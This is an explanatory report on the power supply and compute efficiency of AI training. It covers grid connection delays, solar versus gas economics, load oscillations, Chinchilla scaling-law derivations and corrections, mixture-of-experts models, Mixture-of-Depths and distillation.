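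Vahdat would still rather connect to the grid than run a separate power system. A site that generated its own power with reliability above 99.99% would need about twice the generating capacity it uses, while a utility can spread its reserves over many customers. Training makes power harder to supply because it favors gigawatt-scale sites, where the chips are close together and exchange data quickly. Serving can use smaller sites near users, and Vahdat told Latitude Media (2026) that Google's shift towards serving allows it to distribute its computing more widely.

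Utilities tell Google to expect waits of five and sometimes ten years, according to Marsden Hanna, the company's head of energy policy, quoted in *Google's biggest AI problem is the power grid* (Colman, 2026). Google has a reason to stress the problem, because Hanna was speaking while Congress considered a bill that would help the company by speeding up permits for power lines. But *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports similar delays, with connection queues of more than five years in some regions and waiting lists of four to seven years for gas turbines. Transformers, the special steel used to make them, and high-voltage circuit breakers are also in short supply.

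Individual power plants may also be too small. Ostrovsky notes that the largest in the United States can generate around 7 GW, while a frontier training run could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. Developers could instead draw on several plants or split a run between sites.

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), four researchers at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also at Epoch AI, argues that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but demand was flat too, so this is weak evidence that suppliers could not respond to a customer who needed power quickly.

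xAI has shown what paying extra can achieve. It brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Colossus and its turbines also show a cost that does not appear on the electricity bill, because concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in the surrounding neighbourhoods. At a larger scale, Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt data centres in two years or less.

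Data centres can also use spare grid capacity, which is available for most of the year because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand. According to Ostrovsky, if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at the right hours, that could free up 76 GW on the grid. He adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy. It is difficult for training runs because all the chips have to work together, so an operator would have to slow or pause the whole run.

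The evidence up to November 2026 better supports a delay in growth than a ceiling on it. Companies opened sites of 800 MW to 1 GW despite the queues, and the record for site power kept doubling. This is evidence against the premise that companies have no way around the utilities. The same methods may not work for a 5 GW site, though. Newkirk and colleagues expect the supply of idle plants and rental turbines to run out eventually. The evidence is also consistent with Vahdat's example, because a company that wants 1 GW this year and gets 700 MW is short of power this year, even if it can buy the rest later.

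### Why delay costs more than electricity

The study by Newkirk and colleagues estimates the cost of that wait. It compares four ways to power a site with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW: a grid connection, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs for a solar plant with batteries. One solar design distributes alternating current (AC), as the public grid does, and the other distributes direct current (DC). Because solar panels produce DC and chips use it, the DC design avoids some conversion losses and equipment.

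Newkirk and colleagues first calculated the lifetime cost per kilowatt-hour of each power source at each location in the continental United States, and the grid is usually cheapest. They then added the value of the computation a company forgoes while waiting for power, using the H100 rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour. In their model, a solar plant takes two years to build, a gas plant takes four, and a grid connection takes between two and a half and five, depending on the state.

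Delay costs more than expensive electricity. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Grid electricity costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston, and power from a DC solar plant in West Texas would cost 27 cents in the model. Solar would therefore add 21.5 cents to the cost of running the chip for an hour, less than a tenth of its hourly rent. For the whole site, the more expensive electricity adds about $16 million a month, while a month of delay loses computing worth $175 million.

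At these prices, each month saved pays for about eleven months of the more expensive electricity. A solar plant would recover its extra cost over the 25-year life of the panels if it opened three years before the grid connection, but not if it opened only one year before. This matches the study's finding that the grid remains the best choice in East Texas, where connections take about three years and electricity is cheap.

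Once Newkirk and colleagues included the value of time, DC solar was the cheapest option in 85% of locations across the country. When they assumed that a gas plant takes three years instead of four, DC solar was cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

The size of this effect depends on the value placed on an idle chip. The study counts the full rent for every month of waiting, as if the company already had the chips and could have used them elsewhere. A company that delays buying chips until the power is ready loses less. In the median location, solar and the grid cost the same if a chip-hour is valued at $1.61, so a value moderately below the study's rent would reverse the result in many places. But a company racing to finish a frontier model may value an hour of training far above the rental price.

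The case for solar is weaker than the case for speed. Some of the safety equipment for large DC systems is not yet sold, and nobody has tested a complete system of this kind above 100 MW. Sunlight matters too, especially the longest run of cloudy days, because the batteries have to last through it. Electricity came out at 21 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site in Colorado and 61 cents for one in northern California, although the two get nearly the same yearly sunlight.

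The grid side of the comparison is also uncertain, because the connection times come from records of power plants that wanted to join the grid, and data centres may wait for longer or shorter periods. The study also leaves out the cost of new lines and substations, and including it would make the grid less attractive. Google says it pays for the lines and substations its own sites require. Elsewhere, utilities often recover such costs from all their customers.

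### Power swings during training

Even a site with enough power can cause trouble for the grid. A training run's demand is almost flat over an hour or a day, but it can rise and fall steeply within a second because the chips alternate between heavy arithmetic and exchanging their results.

The chips in a training run work through each step together, so they all reach the point where they exchange data at about the same time. Newkirk and colleagues report that a single server's power can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and these changes coincide across the whole cluster. In ordinary computing, thousands of unrelated jobs start and stop at different times, so their changes in power draw largely cancel out.

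Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this pattern as a cycle that repeats roughly once a second. Heavy computation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power then drops by about 30% on average while the chips synchronise. They chose this frequency because monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to grid disturbances near 1 Hz. Under this model, demand at a site that draws 1,000 MW during computation would fall by about 300 MW and recover roughly every second.

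The grid has to match supply and demand continuously. When demand jumps, the rotating generators slow down slightly, and when it falls they speed up. Groups of generators in different regions also swing against one another at natural frequencies. If a data centre's demand pulses near one of these frequencies, each pulse can add to the swings, and the effect can reach places far from the data centre.

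Ko and Zhu simulated this on simplified models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Larger individual sites made the oscillations worse, as did demand that fluctuated close to a single frequency. Spreading data centres over several locations did not reliably help and could strengthen several of the grid's natural oscillations at once, so splitting a training run across sites may not solve the power problem. The simulated loads were hypothetical because measurements from the newest sites were not public, and the inputs came from smaller systems.

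Without smoothing, fluctuations in the computers' power demand can disrupt other servers in the same building and sensitive equipment nearby, including in hospitals. Operators can smooth demand before it reaches the grid by using batteries or other storage to supply the peaks and recharge in the dips. They can also use power electronics to separate the computers from the incoming supply. In the designs that Newkirk and colleagues studied, passing all the computers' electricity through such a converter would add about 6% to the cost of energy.

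## Choosing model size and data for a fixed compute budget

A developer using a fixed number of chips for a fixed time can perform only a fixed number of operations. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can train on. Both options use roughly the same energy, but the quality of the resulting models can differ a lot. In 2022 DeepMind worked out the best balance between model size and training data, and found that it and its competitors had been building models several times too large for their compute budgets.

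Researchers compare such models by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. It can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

### The earlier rule

Kaplan and colleagues had studied the same trade-off at OpenAI in 2020, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to compute^0.73, while the best amount of text grew only in proportion to compute^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

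The largest models of the following two years fit this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, or one to two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens.

### The formula and its optimum

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed that the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, follows this formula:

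L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate A, B, E, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

With a compute budget C, the number of tokens has to be C/(6N). Substituting this for D leaves N as the only unknown:

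L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term but increases the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(1−a)

where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

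If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and with four times the compute, the best model is twice as large and trained on twice as much text. The best number of tokens per parameter is then (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. DeepMind's results put this ratio at around 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is 0.35. The ratio therefore depends on fitted constants, which could differ for other text or model designs.

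### Three ways to estimate the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated a in three ways.

1. *Training curves.* They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss. The best sizes grew with an exponent a of 0.50.
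2. *Fixed budgets.* They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each one. For every budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a valley. They fitted a parabola to it and took the lowest point as the best size, which gave an exponent of 0.49. The largest of these budgets was about 0.5% of Gopher's.
3. *Fitting the formula.* They fitted the loss formula to all the final losses at once and calculated the optimum from the constants, which gave 0.46.

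For a compute budget equal to Gopher's, estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher. The rule of thumb gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, but DeepMind's more complete counts for Gopher are 5.8 and 6.3 × 10^23.

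| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, after five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

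Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also predicted text better on every part of a large test collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on this result because Chinchilla trained on four times as much text and was therefore more likely to have seen some of the test material.

The comparison is also flawed because DeepMind switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. This change alone improved smaller models, so some of Chinchilla's advantage may be unrelated to its size. A smaller experiment avoids this problem. DeepMind used 10^21 FLOP each to train a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the best size under Kaplan's rule, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the best size under its own rule. Both had the same batch size and peak learning rate, and the smaller model performed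 better.

Chinchilla also needs only a quarter of Gopher's compute to run. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 140 billion FLOP to process or generate, compared with 560 billion for Gopher. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the compute saved equals that used in Chinchilla's entire training run. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory instead of Gopher's 560, so the model fits on fewer chips.

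### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It usually rises during a warm-up period and then falls gradually until the end of the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. When they measured the loss early in a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at that point. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

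Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They started from a close imitation of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell like this:

| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
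| Also counting the output layer's operations | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

The output layer calculates the probability of each possible next token. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models but 90% for the smallest, which distorted the trend. The warm-up had a similar effect. It lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Because these models had to train too long to get past it, the best model at low budgets looked smaller than it should have, and the best size seemed to grow too fast with compute.

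Learning-rate decay, the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues had offered, made little difference to the exponent. Porian and colleagues got the Chinchilla exponent without it, although it does lower the loss.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the *embeddings*, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied DeepMind's loss formula to models of Kaplan's sizes and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Experiments by Porian and colleagues suggest that counting explains less of the disagreement. Kaplan's 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, and the uncorrected result was 0.88.

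All these errors shrink as models grow, so the rule behind the oversized models of 2020 to 2022 came largely from errors in small-model experiments, which were extrapolated to models a hundred times larger.

### Errors in DeepMind's own estimates

DeepMind's third method also contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. Their constants differed from DeepMind's:

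| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best size at Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 40 billion |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 72 billion |

DeepMind's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the company had trained Chinchilla on 20. Its uncertainty range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the problem arose because the fitting software averaged the errors instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers made it stop too early. The paper had also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which made its formula fit the data noticeably worse.

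The correction supports the main result, because it makes the third method agree with the other two. The corrected exponent is 0.51, and the best use of Gopher's compute is a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the chart's data and got an exponent of about 0.50, with an uncertainty range over 40 times wider than DeepMind's.

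By the corrected formula, a model with 47 billion parameters, trained on 890 billion tokens, would match Gopher's loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute, and so about half the energy on the same hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the saving from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's grows with scale, from a 1.75-fold reduction in compute for models on the scale of GPT-2 to a 4-fold reduction for models on the scale of PaLM. Smaller errors matter less, since missing the best model size by a factor of two wastes only about 16% of the compute.

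The fixed-budget method, which Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have all used, can also pick the wrong model size and number of tokens. It fits a parabola to the loss, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the valley in the loss is not exactly a parabola. The error grows if α and β differ or if the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. In Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. At the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, that would waste 6.5% of the compute. Training that model took an estimated 33 to 39 GWh, so the waste would be 2.1 to 2.5 GWh, more than it took to train GPT-3.

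### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio of about 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

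The corrected formula shows the trade-off between training and serving compute, though its constants don't strictly apply to Meta's data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same predicted loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much, but would then need about four times as many operations for every token it served. The smaller model's savings in serving offset its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. A service that answered a billion messages a day, at 500 tokens each, would reach that total in just over three weeks.

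Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added serving costs to the formula and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But constants fitted only to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated the benefit of additional text at extreme ratios. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example would therefore probably have a higher loss than predicted, and the break-even point would come later.

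Reasoning models strengthen the case for small models because they may attempt a problem many times. A serving budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, and found that the best ratio was far above 20 training tokens per parameter. They confirmed this by training such models, and the advantage remained after further fine-tuning. But their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the measure assumes that the correct attempt can be identified, as a checker can do in mathematics or programming.

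Developers who train a model past the optimum use more energy in training to save energy when serving it. According to Czech and colleagues, this is normal for small and medium-sized models, but developers still often train their largest models near the optimum. Outsiders can't check whether Gemini follows this pattern because its size and token count are secret.

### Limited text and reinforcement learning

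Following the rule takes a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about the compute of recent frontier runs, and that a model ten times larger would need 216 trillion tokens. If a developer runs out of text, increasing the model's size can still reduce the second term of the formula, but the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β.

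Developers can repeat text when they run short of it, but DeepMind's runs used less than one full pass of their data, so the fitted formula doesn't show how much a second pass helps. Repetition might shift the best split towards larger models. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 for model size on a small dataset and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of it.

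The formula also covers only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that usually follows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied how to divide compute between the two stages, using small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. When compute was limited, almost all of it was best used for pre-training, since a weak model gained little from practice. As compute increased, the best share for reinforcement learning grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The best split also depended on how many attempts the models had at each puzzle. Reinforcement learning clearly improved their first attempts, but when they had 16, additional pre-training often helped more.

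Nobody has yet found a rule for reinforcement learning equivalent to 20 tokens per parameter, and there may not be one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with compute and then levels off at a point that depends on the model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems.

### Newer scaling laws

DeepMind's formula assumes that the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) drops this assumption and predicts most held-out training runs more accurately, with less than half the error in some tests. On one full dataset, however, it was hardly better for the runs furthest from those used to fit it, and these distant runs matter most to a company planning a much larger model.

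A formula that fits better doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds the batch size and the number of training steps to the formula. The new formula's estimates of the best model size agree with those from a Chinchilla-style formula only over a narrow range of compute, and the paper warns against relying on it to choose model size.

In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token can vary separately, so the rule has to account for both rather than just use new constants. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that, at a fixed compute budget, making a model sparser raises the optimal total number of parameters, lowers the optimal number of active parameters and reduces the loss.

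## Sparse models, distillation and data selection

The Chinchilla rule assumes that every token passes through every parameter and that all text is about equally useful for training. The first assumption doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Data selection departs from the second by skipping examples that would teach the model little, and distillation lets a model learn more from each piece of text. All three get more capability out of each operation, but they save compute at different stages, and each adds overhead that the best-known figures often omit.

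### How a mixture-of-experts model works

In each layer of a Transformer, a *feed-forward network* follows the attention operation and processes each token separately. These networks usually hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks side by side, called *experts*, and a small *router* picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts makes the model larger but adds almost no arithmetic per token.

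The general idea dates from 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google Brain developed the version that language models use, with up to thousands of experts but only a few active for each example. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), also from Google, simplified the method by sending each token to just one expert.

The router multiplies the numbers that represent a token, x, by a matrix W, which gives a score h_i for each expert. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

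p_i = e^(h_i) ÷ Σ_j e^(h_j), where h = Wx

The token goes to the experts with the highest probabilities. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability, p_i. This multiplication lets the router learn. A small change to W rarely changes which experts are chosen, but it changes p_i, so the training software can calculate whether a higher or lower p_i would have reduced the error.

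Routers tend to favor a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others with little to do. Fedus and colleagues therefore gave each expert a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 80 tokens. Any further tokens skip the expert and continue to the next layer unchanged. If fewer than 80 arrive, the chip fills the empty places with blanks and does the arithmetic anyway. To keep the load even, Fedus and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss:

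penalty = 0.01 × N × Σ f_i × P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gave that expert. The penalty is 0.01 if the experts share the tokens equally, and approaches 0.01 × N if one expert gets them all. With this penalty, typically fewer than 1% of tokens were not processed by their assigned expert.

### Counting the operations per token

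Google DeepMind released its open model family Gemma 4 in both sparse and dense versions, which allows a direct comparison. The sparse model, 26B-A4B, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for each token. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the router in each layer picks 8 of 128 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. The 31B model is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The smaller E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as the sparse model.

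The operation counts in this table are calculated with the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter for serving and 6 for training. The scores are from *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

| | E4B | 26B-A4B (sparse) | 31B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 4.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 31 billion |
| FLOP per token, serving | 9 billion | 7.6 billion | 62 billion |
| FLOP per token, training | 27 billion | 23 billion | 186 billion |
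| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 69.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 42.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| MRCR (finding items in long texts) | 25.4 | 44.1 | 66.4 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (computer tasks) | 8.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |

The sparse model does about an eighth of the dense model's arithmetic for each token. It nearly matches the dense model on exam questions and mathematics but falls far behind on long texts and computer tasks. It does much better than E4B on every test in the table, with slightly less arithmetic. The technical report's account of pre-training doesn't give the number of tokens, so each model's total training compute is unknown.

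### What sparsity costs in memory and communication

Sparsity reduces arithmetic but saves hardly any memory. A token may be routed to any of the experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the sparse Gemma model takes up 52 gigabytes and the dense one 64.

When the model generates text for one user, the chips fetch only the active parameters, about 7.6 gigabytes per token. This advantage largely disappears when the model serves many users at once. If routers chose 8 of 128 experts evenly and at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 98% of the experts in each layer. The chips would then fetch nearly the whole model at every step, though they would still do only an eighth of the arithmetic.

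Spreading the experts over many chips also slows training, because tokens have to travel to their expert and back. Fedus and colleagues compared a Switch model with T5-Base, a dense Google model that does the same number of operations per token. On the same 32 TPU cores, T5-Base processed 1,600 examples per second and the Switch model 1,000. The utilisation term in the energy formula was therefore more than a third lower for the Switch model.

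The Switch model still took far less time to train to a given quality. It reached a chosen loss in 63 hours, while T5-Large, a bigger dense model, took 131 hours on the same hardware. Switch therefore used roughly half the energy. In the best case, Fedus and colleagues report a sevenfold speed-up over a dense model with the same computing resources, and a fourfold speed-up over the much larger T5-XXL. These savings are measured in hours on real machines, so they already include the lost utilisation.

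Sparse models are also more likely to become unstable during training. When Fedus and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, training failed. Using 32-bit arithmetic everywhere fixed this but reduced the speed from 1,390 to 1,160 examples per second. They recovered the speed by using 32-bit arithmetic only inside the router.

### DeepMind's scaling laws for sparse models

Google Brain's results left open how the benefit of experts changes as models grow. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, studied this at DeepMind with 168 models that had up to 512 experts per layer. They tried three kinds of router, including one that learns nothing and assigns each token to an expert by its number in the vocabulary. All three improved on dense models at every size tested. The loss L followed this formula:

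log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off at the extremes. Both a and b are negative, so more parameters and more experts each lower the loss. But c is positive, which means experts help less as the model gets larger.

The formula gives the size of the dense model that would perform as well as a given sparse model. With the constants for the best router and 128 experts, a sparse model with 5 million active parameters would match a dense model with about 50 million, a tenfold gain. The dense equivalent is about 4.6 billion parameters for a sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters, but only about 155 billion for one with 100 billion. At 937 billion active parameters, experts would no longer help.

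The figures for large models are doubtful because every model in the study trained on 130 billion tokens. That is 100 tokens per parameter for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, but only 1.3 for a model with 100 billion. Clark and colleagues expect the limit to rise when models train on more text. Recent open models stay well below the limit anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

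Clark and colleagues recommended 64 or 128 experts, with one active per token. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 has 128 experts but activates eight of them per token, plus a shared expert.

Google uses mixture-of-experts models in production. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes all the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro the same way. Neither description includes the number of experts or active parameters.

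### Mixture-of-Depths: letting tokens skip layers

A mixture-of-experts model does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, even though some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried giving some tokens less computation. A router scores all the tokens in a sequence, and only those with the highest scores go through the layer's attention and feed-forward network. The others skip the layer unchanged.

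Engineers fix the number of tokens each layer processes in advance, so they know exactly how much arithmetic it will do. The best design sent 256 of 2,048 tokens through every second layer and all of them through the layers in between, so a layer processes 56% of the tokens on average. The saving in attention is larger, because comparing 256 tokens with one another takes 1/64 as many operations as comparing 2,048.

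Raposo and colleagues gave the new models and ordinary Transformers the same training compute. One model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model of the same size, and each of its training steps was over 60% faster. It was trained for more steps, so the two runs took about equally long. The method therefore saves compute mainly in serving, where some models needed less than half as many operations per forward pass for the same loss. Putting the savings into a larger model instead improved the training objective by up to 1.5% for the same training compute.

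The router can't choose the highest-scoring tokens while the model is generating text, because whether a token is among the top 256 depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues solved this by training a small additional network to predict the router's choice from the current token alone. The network was soon right at least 97% of the time, and the model's predictions got only slightly worse.

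The largest of these experiments used 10^20 FLOP and models with up to 3 billion parameters. A frontier run uses about a million times as much compute. Raposo and colleagues also combined Mixture-of-Depths with mixture-of-experts and found that the benefits added up, but again only in small models. Google DeepMind's descriptions of the Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4 architectures don't mention Mixture-of-Depths, so they provide no public evidence that it has reached production.

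### Distillation

Mixture-of-experts and Mixture-of-Depths change the model itself, whereas distillation changes what it learns from. In ordinary pre-training, the model sees only which token came next. If a text reads "she poured herself a cup of tea", the training software rewards a high probability for "tea" and treats "coffee" as just as wrong as "gravel". In distillation, a larger *teacher* model reads the same text and gives its own probabilities, perhaps 55% for "tea" and 35% for "coffee". The smaller *student* learns to match them by minimising this loss:

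loss = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gave 100% probability to the actual next token, this would be the ordinary loss. The probabilities it gives to other tokens let the student learn more from each training token, although researchers still disagree about exactly why distillation works.

Google DeepMind uses distillation for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below, as it did in the Gemini 1.5 series. It stores the teacher model's probabilities in advance. Gemini shares its tokenizer with Gemma 4, which has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, would take more than 500 petabytes. The Gemini team therefore keeps only k probabilities for each position, which still multiplies the size of the training data by k. The team considers this worthwhile because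 of the "significant quality improvement" in the smaller models, but doesn't quantify the improvement.

It is less clear how Google trained its more recent small models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as built on the "reasoning foundation" of Gemini 3 Pro, which might mean it was distilled from that model. The Gemma 4 report says only that pre-training was similar to Gemma 3's.

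Fedus and colleagues distilled their sparse models into dense ones that were up to 99% smaller but kept only about 30% of the sparse models' quality advantage over ordinary dense training. The distilled models avoid the extra memory needed to serve sparse ones.

### When the teacher costs more than it saves

The student is cheap to serve because it is small, and distillation makes it good enough to replace a larger model. Whether it also saves training compute depends on who pays for the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, examined this at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In simplified form, they counted the compute like this:

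total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher.

Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, with a teacher the size of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens):

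| Part of the process | FLOP | Compared with training the student |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1 |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10^23 | 12 |

If the developer already has the teacher and its stored probabilities, only the first row counts. If the developer needs the teacher only for this student, the process takes 16 times as much compute as training the student alone.

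A smaller teacher would need less compute, so Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best teacher for each compute budget. Even then, training a teacher for a single student always gave a worse result than using the same compute to train the student directly. Distillation gave better results only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute threshold that rose with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training matched it.

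A better teacher doesn't always help, either. When the teacher was far more capable than the student, the student had trouble imitating it and ended up worse than with a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues call this the *capacity gap*. They found that only the teacher's loss affected the student, so a small teacher trained for a long time was as good as a large one with the same loss, and took less compute to run.

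Google is well placed to benefit from distillation because it already trains large Gemini models to sell and can use them as teachers. It can also reuse the same stored probabilities for several students. The threshold may still matter, since developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Busbridge and colleagues measured loss on a single English dataset, and their largest students were probably much smaller than a Flash model.

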